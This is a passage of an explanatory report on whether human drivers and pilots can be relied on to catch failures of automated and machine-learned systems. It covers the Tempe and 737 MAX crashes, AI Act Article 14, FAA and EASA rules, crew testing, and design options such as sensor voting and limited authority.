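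With BlueCruise, Ford's engineers made the same trade-off as Uber's did with the one-second delay in Tempe. They accepted some missed hazards in exchange for fewer false alarms, and relied on the driver to catch what the system missed. NHTSA stepped up its investigation of BlueCruise in January 2025, after fatal night-time collisions with stationary vehicles. It reported that the system did not respond to stationary objects at 62 mph and above because it was designed to avoid braking for false detections.

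Like accident reports on process plants, crash counts leave out the errors that people corrected, so the 211 crashes could be a tiny or a large share of Autopilot's mistakes. But the crashes show that drivers sometimes failed to respond even when they had enough time.

UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, applies to driver-supervised systems in the many countries that use UN vehicle rules, but not in the United States. It requires the car to monitor whether the driver is engaged, to warn a driver who has looked away for five seconds, and to escalate if she does not respond. Earlier on the trip that ended in the Tempe crash, the operator looked down for 26.5 seconds straight, which a five-second warning would have interrupted. But her last look down before the crash lasted about five seconds, so the warning would have come at about the time she looked up anyway.

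### What regulators ask of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, spot anomalies, resist the habit of accepting its output, and override or stop it. Under a July 2026 amendment, the duties for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 14 does not directly cover most cars and aircraft, because the Act leaves them to separate safety laws, in which the EU must take the Act's requirements into account.

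A provider can satisfy the wording of Article 14 with a clear display, good instructions and a stop button, without measuring how many errors people catch with them. The article does mention the tendency to over-rely on a machine, unlike the older aviation rules on crediting the pilot.

The FAA wants manufacturers to treat problems between people and automation as ordinary human-factors issues, "and not as AI issues", unless AI introduces risks that other automation does not have. Manufacturers would keep following the existing guidance, which requires them to justify their assumptions about the crew. This is reasonable for a learned function that fails in familiar ways. But an output that is wrong while every monitor shows normal operation seems a good candidate for the exception, and the agency does not say whether it qualifies.

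The FAA also plans to start with low-risk uses and allow more critical ones as experience grows. It suggests starting with functions whose failure would be "minor". But if an analyst rated a failure as minor by counting on the pilot to catch it, a learned function could enter service as low-risk because of an assumption nobody has tested with the kind of error such functions make.

The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, set out its approach to AI in a 2024 concept paper and opened a consultation on detailed rules in November 2025. EASA grades AI by how much of the decision stays with a person, and adds objectives for explaining outputs to the crew and designing the interface. Of the four approaches, EASA's comes closest to requiring evidence about people, but it does not specify what share of errors a crew must detect.

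| Rule or proposal | Means to intervene | Evidence that people detect errors |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Required | Not required |
| UN Regulation 171 | Required | Monitoring of engagement, not of whether drivers notice errors |
| FAA roadmap | Left to existing rules | No new requirement |
| EASA proposals | Required | Human-factors objectives, but no minimum rate |

### Whether people and learned systems cover for each other

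Supporters of human supervision can argue that a person and a learned system make different mistakes, so each can catch what the other misses. A driver can also see the road for herself when the machine misreads it, unlike the operator at Texas City, who depended on a false level reading.

The Tempe crash supports this. The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, while the car was still leaving a curve, and the NTSB thought that even an attentive driver might not have seen her yet. From 3.9 seconds before impact, a driver scanning the road normally could have seen her and would have been very unlikely to mistake her for a car. The machine was better at detecting her than a person would have been, but worse at recognising her. An early alert about an unidentified object in the road could have given the operator up to 1.7 seconds more, but alerting this early would also have caused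 many false alarms.

How much the two cover for each other depends on whether they fail in the same conditions. Suppose a system misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and its driver would miss one in 20. If the misses are unrelated, both miss the same pedestrian once in 20,000 encounters. Now suppose that a fifth of the encounters happen at night, when both do worse:

| | Day | Night | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
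| Share of encounters | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| System misses | 0.025% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Driver misses | 1% | 21% | 5% |
| Both miss | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 1,190 | 1 in 5,900 |

The overall miss rates are the same as before, but the driver and the system now both miss the same pedestrian more than three times as often. The figures are invented, but Wang and colleagues' result for night driving suggests that real drivers' misses follow this pattern. Cameras also lose detail in the dark. Radar and lidar do not need daylight, so a system that uses them may share fewer misses with its driver.

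Mistakes that differ from a person's are also harder to anticipate. A driver can guess that the system will have difficulty in fog because she does, but she has no reason to expect it to have difficulty with a woman pushing a bicycle. The FAA warns manufacturers against presenting AI as a copilot because its malfunctions are "notably different" from a human's. A pilot who thinks of AI as a colleague may look for the wrong malfunctions.

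The designer also has to decide whether the person or the system prevails when they disagree. In the air taxi that Bhattacharyya and colleagues modelled, the pilot can reject the software's warning about an unreliable position sensor. One of the safety requirements they prove is that if she does, the aircraft keeps using the sensor. This protects her from a false warning, but if the warning is correct, her mistake leaves the aircraft relying on an unreliable sensor. If the software could overrule her, she could no longer correct its mistakes.

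## How the assumption can be tested, limited or replaced

### Faults that crews caught

On 7 October 2008 the autopilot of Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, disconnected in cruise. Two minutes later the aircraft suddenly descended without a command from the pilots, then did so again. False spikes in angle-of-attack data and a flaw in the flight control software together caused both descents. Real and false warnings kept recurring, and the crew could not clear the messages. *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures, Malfunctions, and Systems Not Functioning as Expected* (Chandra, Sparko and Kendra, 2023), a review for the FAA, describes how the captain worked around a problem he could not diagnose by relying on the first officer's and standby displays, flying by hand and diverting. Twelve people were seriously injured, but nobody died.

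Flights like this are the best argument for crediting people. An automatic safeguard can handle only the faults its designers thought of, but this crew handled a situation it had no specific training for. Chandra and colleagues also cite a working group that found malfunctions threatening the flight path on 20% of normal flights. Almost all such flights land safely, so crews and equipment together must cope very well. However, the 20% covers every kind of malfunction, and how crews handle a hydraulic leak that triggers an alert is a poor guide to how they handle a false reading that triggers none.

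Nobody can calculate a detection rate from accident files, because they omit the faults that people caught. Suppose the hypothetical trim sensor fails 1,000 times across a fleet. Crews stop 990 of the runaways, and ten aircraft crash. Investigators study all ten crashes, while one in 20 of the successful crews voluntarily reports the fault. The detection rate would appear to be 0% from the accident files alone and 100% from the voluntary reports alone. Combining the two gives about 50 successes in 60 events, or 83%. The true rate is 99%, which is still far below the 99.99% that the single-sensor trim would need.

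To learn from successes, Chandra and colleagues searched NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects voluntary reports from crews, for equipment problems between April 2021 and July 2022. They found 456 records and dropped 128 with narratives of 200 words or fewer. They then read the rest in random order until they had 20 malfunctions that affected, or could have affected, control of the aircraft.

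They warn that pilots write these reports from memory, may leave out important details and rarely say how long each step took. The selection of reports probably added some bias too. The search looked for words such as "alert", "warning" and "divert", so it could easily miss a silent fault that a pilot noticed and corrected without a checklist. A crew that fixed a fault easily also has less to write about, so its report is more likely to fall below the 200-word minimum.

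In most of the 20 events the malfunction began suddenly, with an alert or an obvious loss of instruments. A few crews noticed the problem before any alert. One found a fuel imbalance during a routine check, and another noticed engine vibration during the climb. But crews had trouble diagnosing the malfunction in about half the events. Hardly any fixed it in the air, and nearly all diverted or turned back.

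These crews mostly succeeded by landing the aircraft, which requires time but not a correct diagnosis. That supports crediting people when they have half an hour and a runway within reach. It gives little support for crediting the pilot in the invented trim example, who has only nine seconds.

An older study, *A Review of ASRS Reports* (Burian and Barshi, 2003), found fewer successes. According to Chandra and colleagues, only 25 of its 107 reports of emergencies and abnormal events described situations that the crew handled well. Crews did well in emergencies they had trained for but often faced ones they had not trained for. This proportion is not a detection rate either, since pilots may be more likely to report an emergency that went badly.

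Measuring how often crews detect faults requires a list of faults that does not depend on anyone having noticed them. Flight recorders can supply one. An airline could search its recorder data for every flight on which the left and right sensors disagreed, then measure how long the crew took to act. The recorder of the Turkish Airlines 737 had captured many false height readings that pilots never reported. *Human Factors Information and Processes* (Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz, 2024) recommends that the FAA explore something similar with the safety data it already collects from airlines. The paper notes that removing identifying details could be prohibitively expensive and that the FAA would have to respect its agreements on how it uses the data.

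### Testing the response

A manufacturer can test the assumption without waiting for service data by putting crews in a simulator and causing the fault, but the result depends heavily on how it runs the test.

Engineers should inject the root fault and let the aircraft's own software produce the effects. For the invented trim, this means making the simulated sensor read 280 knots, so that every display and warning that uses the probe is wrong too. If they only move the stabiliser, as Boeing did when it tested MCAS, the pilot has a much easier problem. A failure condition with several possible causes may need several tests.

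The simulator also has to reproduce every alert the fault sets off, as the NTSB's 2019 recommendations imply. *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), by a working group of the General Aviation Manufacturers Association, adds that manufacturers should extend such tests beyond the parts of the aircraft they have changed. A new function can interact with old equipment in unexpected ways.

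The pilots should resemble the people who will fly the aircraft, and they should not know in advance what will be tested. Chandra and colleagues describe an experiment in which Au (2005) told 16 airline pilots that he was designing new alerting systems, so they did not review their emergency procedures beforehand. He then showed them a poster of a Boeing 737 cockpit and described the signs of five failures, including a runaway stabiliser. The pilots had difficulty identifying the causes and choosing the right procedures. Real cues, such as the feel of a heavy control column, might have helped them, but sitting in a quiet room with no aircraft to fly might have made the task easier.

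There is disagreement about which pilots are representative. The 2020 US law on aircraft certification requires operational evaluations to include airline pilots with different levels of experience, including pilots from foreign airlines. Cardosi and colleagues interviewed ten FAA staff about the boards that evaluate new aircraft and set minimum pilot training. The staff welcomed airline pilots, but several objected to foreign ones because the FAA does not control their training and would not know how to interpret a failure by one of them. This objection is reasonable if the purpose is to compare two cockpits, but it is a poor reason to exclude foreign pilots from a test of the detection assumption, because manufacturers sell airliners worldwide and both 737 MAX crashes involved foreign airlines.

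These evaluations usually include only two or three crews besides FAA pilots. Even if three crews all succeed, the true success rate could be as low as 37% (at 95% confidence, using the same calculation as for drivers in steering tests).

Published response times are scarce, partly because manufacturers treat theirs as proprietary. Cardosi and colleagues found these:

| Situation | Response time |
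|---|---|
| Alert that requires immediate action (simulator studies from the early 1980s) | 8–11 s |
| Early collision-avoidance system tells the pilot to climb or descend | 1–7 s |
| Later prototype of the same system, with 40 s of advance notice and repeated practice | Under 2 s |
| Automation unexpectedly levels the aircraft during a descent | 18 s on average for the 7 of 16 pilots who solved the problem |
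| Birds disable both engines | 35 s (an NTSB assumption, including the decision on what to do) |

Pilots needed 2 or 3 of the 8 to 11 seconds in the first row to notice the message, and the other 6 to 8 to decide and begin to act. The FAA's 3-second delay covers roughly the same stage as those 6 to 8 seconds. The studies used one type of aircraft, and reading a message may take longer than reacting to a sudden roll, so the results do not prove the 3-second figure wrong for every fault. The collision-avoidance results show how much preparation helps, so a manufacturer that warns its test crews or lets them practise the fault will get the response times of prepared pilots.

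The 18-second average covers only the seven pilots who found the right response. The other nine never found it, so the average does not describe the typical pilot in this experiment. Air traffic control had told the pilots to speed up while descending, but the automation levelled the aircraft to keep it from going too fast. When a display pointed out this conflict, every pilot responded correctly.

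A test report should therefore give the slowest responses and the number of failures as well as the mean. Suppose 20 crews face a runaway of the invented trim with the slower motor, which gives them 14 seconds to recover. Seventeen crews recover in 8 seconds, two in 13 and one in 30. The mean is 9.6 seconds, which is within the limit, but the slowest crew has crashed. At 95% confidence, the crash rate among all crews could be as high as 22%.

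Dropping the slow crew as an outlier would lower the mean to 8.5 seconds and leave no crashes. Cardosi and colleagues ask when an evaluator can justify discounting a pilot's performance, and report that FAA boards had made such decisions by expert judgement alone, without documenting them. The safest rule is to decide before the test what would justify excluding a crew, such as a broken simulator. Slowness cannot be a reason, because the test measures speed. Under this rule, the result of the Boeing test pilot who took more than ten seconds to deal with MCAS would have counted.

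Cardosi and colleagues reject the idea of giving pilots an error probability, as engineers do for components. Pilots vary in skill and training, their performance depends on the situation, and no group of test pilots can represent all pilots. The researchers add that any simulator result is a "best case". These are good reasons not to use a test result in a fault tree as a fixed probability of pilot error. But a test with a few dozen crews can still refute the detection assumption. If 5% of crews fail in the best case, a manufacturer can no longer claim that crews will reliably cope. Confirming a miss rate of one in 10,000, however, would take about 30,000 crews.

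### Checking the assumption on paper

Few companies can afford simulator trials for every line of a functional hazard assessment, and early in a project there may be no cockpit design to simulate. Two recent methods help analysts find weak assumptions by reasoning about them.

EASA's method is in certification memorandum SA-002, which GAMA says was first issued in 2022. Such memoranda are guidance and do not bind manufacturers. According to ifairworthy's *Human Factors Consideration in Aircraft and System Functional Hazard Assessments*, the memorandum covers large aeroplanes and gives a structured way to validate assumptions about crew behaviour. FlightGlobal reported on the proposed version that EASA wanted to fill gaps in existing guidance, including on how crews think when they recognise and diagnose a failure. That emphasis is right for a function that relies on a single sensor. The 737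 MAX pilots noticed within seconds that something was wrong, so they would have passed a check that tested only whether they noticed.

GAMA had found in its 2023 report that there was no guidance on how to validate such assumptions in the United States either. It followed up with GAMA's *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024), which starts from a possible mistake by the crew in the way that a functional hazard assessment starts from a failure. A team with knowledge of human factors, flying, system design and safety works through these steps:

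1. State the assumptions. The crew is qualified, healthy, rested and alert, and makes mistakes anyway.
2. List the tasks that the crew has to perform, including mental ones such as choosing between two explanations.
3. List the mistakes that one can reasonably expect in each task, such as doing it too late, doing only part of it or doing the wrong thing.
4. Grade the effect of each mistake on the usual five-class scale, ignoring anything in the aircraft that would help.
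5. Identify the equipment that helps the crew to manage the mistake, and grade the effect again.

Take the assumption that a pilot will stop a runaway of the single-sensor trim just after take-off. Her tasks are to notice the runaway, recognise that the trim is causing it, push the column forward, switch off the motor and trim by hand. Suppose also that the nearest switch stops the motor only while she holds it down, like the one in Beringer and Harris's simulator. Part of the analysis might look like this:

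| Mistake | Effect without help | Equipment that could help | Effect with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| She does not notice the runaway | Stall (catastrophic) | An alert when the motor runs for unusually long | Steep climb (major), if she responds to the alert in time |
| She switches the motor off too late | Stall (catastrophic) | A slower motor | Steep climb (major), if she is less than 14 seconds late |
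| She releases the switch too soon | Stall (catastrophic) | A switch that keeps the motor off | Steep climb (major) |

The first two rows can be rated "major" only with a new assumption about the pilot, which the team would also have to analyse. If the designers instead limited the trim's authority to 1.5 degrees, all three mistakes would lead to a steep climb at worst, whatever the pilot did. The method is useful because it shows this difference while the design is still easy to change.

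GAMA argues that such an analysis can find mistakes that tests miss. A rare mistake may never occur in a short series of tests, and provoking it on purpose may alert the pilots. But the analysis depends on how well the team describes the cockpit. A team that pictured a turning trim wheel and forgot the airspeed warnings would repeat Boeing's error. GAMA also recommends assessing one mistake at a time, but the captain of Lion Air flight 610 made two, missing the cutout switches and then handing over control without mentioning how much he was trimming.

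GAMA leaves a larger gap in what counts as acceptable. For mistakes in normal operation, it recommends accepting nothing worse than "major". For mistakes made in response to a failure, it recommends no limit because the failure already has its own severity, and it refers manufacturers to the general rule on informing crews. This makes sense for a failure that is hazardous however well the crew responds, but a trim runaway is "major" only because somebody assumed a good response. For failures like that, the severity class that applies after a crew mistake should decide whether the design is acceptable, and GAMA leaves that decision to the manufacturer and the regulator.

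### What followed the NTSB's recommendations

GAMA's method is one of several responses to the 737 MAX crashes. Of the seven recommendations that the NTSB sent the FAA in September 2019, four concern methods and standards:

- **A-19-13:** develop tools for validating assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to serious failures.
- **A-19-14:** write those tools into the regulations and guidance, and re-examine the assumptions that the guidance already permits.
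- **A-19-15:** develop design standards for systems that show pilots more clearly which failure to deal with first.
- **A-19-16:** require such systems on airliners.

In the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020, Congress gave the FAA 30 days to begin an expert review of the assumptions that it and manufacturers rely on. The review had to cover pilots' response times when one failure triggers several conflicting alerts, and differences in pilot training around the world.

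The act also requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including the failure modes of any system that can change the flight path without a command from the crew. That description fits both MCAS and the invented trim. FAA notices 8110.118 to 8110.120 cover this disclosure. Disclosure should make it harder for a manufacturer to expand a function's authority without the FAA's specialists finding out, but a fully disclosed assumption about pilots can still be wrong.

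In research the FAA commissioned for A-19-13, Cardosi and colleagues looked for response times and error rates that FAA staff could use to check a manufacturer's assumptions. They concluded in February 2024 that the published information was insufficient, and proposed a repository of pilot performance data. GAMA's method appeared that December, but it is voluntary and does not supply the missing response times and error rates. *WG-63 SG-2*, a working group page from the European aviation standards body EUROCAE, lists a draft report on human considerations in functional hazard assessments, with a target date of 30 June 2026. GAMA expected parallel work at SAE to inform revisions of the industry's standard safety assessment handbooks.

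The FAA partly addressed A-19-14 in August 2024, when it told manufacturers in a new circular to justify their assumptions about crews. The NTSB had wanted the FAA to prescribe a tool for doing this, but the circular does not. Chandra and colleagues found that the FAA's 2018 flight-test guide still contained an older assumption, the three-second delay.

A-19-15 and A-19-16 seem to be further from completion. Cardosi and colleagues still listed the handling of faults that develop and multiply during a flight as a research gap. The changes Congress ordered for the 737 MAX family in 2022, including a way to switch off false stall warnings, will help pilots set priorities, but only on those aircraft.

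### Five ways to rely less on the person

Designers can also change the function so that less depends on the pilot. These are the main options for the invented trim:

| Design | What the pilot still has to do | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sensors, with the trim switching off when they disagree | Trim by hand after an alert | A second probe, and about twice as many disconnections | Both sensors are wrong in the same way |
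| Three sensors and a majority vote | Nothing after the first sensor failure | Two more probes, and software to choose between readings | Two wrong readings outvote the right one |
| One sensor checked against a calculated speed | Trim by hand after an alert | Developing and testing the calculation for every flight condition | A slow drift stays within the permitted difference |
| Limited authority | Correct the speed eventually | A less capable function | Repeated movements add up |
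| Automatic shutdown when the trim behaves abnormally | Trim by hand, perhaps at short notice | Unnecessary shutdowns | The fault never reaches the trigger, or the shutdown has silently failed |

Using two sensors protects well against independent failures, but less well against failures with a common cause. If each sensor fails once in 100,000 hours and flights last five hours, both fail independently on the same flight about once in two billion hours. But if 1% of sensor failures come from something like ice that affects both probes alike, the trim follows a false reading once in 10 million hours.

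That is still 100 times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition. The pilot would have to catch 99 of every 100 such runaways, compared with 9,999 of every 10,000 with one sensor. That success rate is much more realistic, but these runaways are also the hardest to catch, because the two readings agree, so no alert sounds, and both pilots' displays may be wrong. Ice blocked more than one airspeed probe on Air France flight 447, so an analyst cannot treat the failure of more than one sensor as theoretical.

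A third sensor keeps a function working after one sensor fails. This is essential if the aircraft cannot fly without that function, but less useful for a trim system that can safely switch off. Voting can even make a common cause more dangerous. If ice blocks two of the three sensors and their false readings match, the software rejects the one correct reading, whereas in a two-sensor system ice would have to block both sensors to mislead the computer. Switching the trim off whenever any sensor disagrees avoids this problem but loses the advantage of having three. The voting software can also have flaws. The A330 in the Qantas accident had three angle-of-attack sensors, and the false spikes still affected its controls.

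A calculated value avoids drilling another hole in the fuselage. In steady flight the wing's lift roughly equals the aircraft's weight, so the computer can estimate the speed:

speed ≈ √(2 × weight ÷ (air density × wing area × lift coefficient))

The lift coefficient describes how much lift the wing produces for its size and speed, and it rises with the angle of attack. An aircraft flying at 180 knots needs a much larger angle of attack than it would at 280, so the computer can recognise a reading of 280 as false.

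The estimate is less precise than a good probe. If the crew enters a weight that is 10% too high, the calculated speed is about 5% too high, or 9 knots at 180 knots. The designers have to allow for such errors, for example by permitting a difference of 25 knots between the calculated and measured speeds. A sudden jump of 100 knots exceeds this at once, but a drift of two knots a minute takes more than 12 minutes. By then the trim may have slowed the aircraft by 25 knots, so the permitted difference has to be small enough to leave a margin above the stall. The calculation also needs an angle-of-attack sensor, which can fail, and the trim still has to switch off when the two speeds disagree.

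Automatic shutdown can work even with a single sensor if it responds to the motor's behaviour. Suppose normal trimming never needs more than three seconds of continuous movement. If the motor moves the trim at 0.4 degrees per second, a timer that stops it after three seconds limits the runaway to 1.2 degrees, well below the 2 degrees that lead to a stall. The timer must then keep the trim off until the pilot resets it, or the motor will start again. A slow drift in the sensor's reading would not trigger the timer, because the trim would follow it in many short movements. The timer can also break without anyone noticing, so mechanics have to test it at intervals.

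Shutting down the automation is a good solution only when the person can manage without the function it performs. A pilot can trim by hand if the aircraft is still close to balanced, but she may struggle if an autopilot has been masking a large imbalance. The driver of a steer-by-wire car cannot steer at all without the system.

Combining methods works better than perfecting one, because different methods fail in different circumstances. Comparing two sensors catches a single false reading, and limiting the software's authority protects the aircraft when both readings are wrong or the software has an error. Boeing's redesign of MCAS uses both methods.

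Some functions need too much authority for a limit to make them safe. A car's automated steering must be able to turn the wheels far enough to follow a bend, which is also far enough to leave a straight road. If the function is machine-learned, a second camera may not help, because the same program can misinterpret both images. A separate, simpler system can provide the comparison, as the Volvo's own emergency braking did after Uber decided to leave it switched on. Such a system has its own false alarms and blind spots, but it works even when the driver is not looking at the road.
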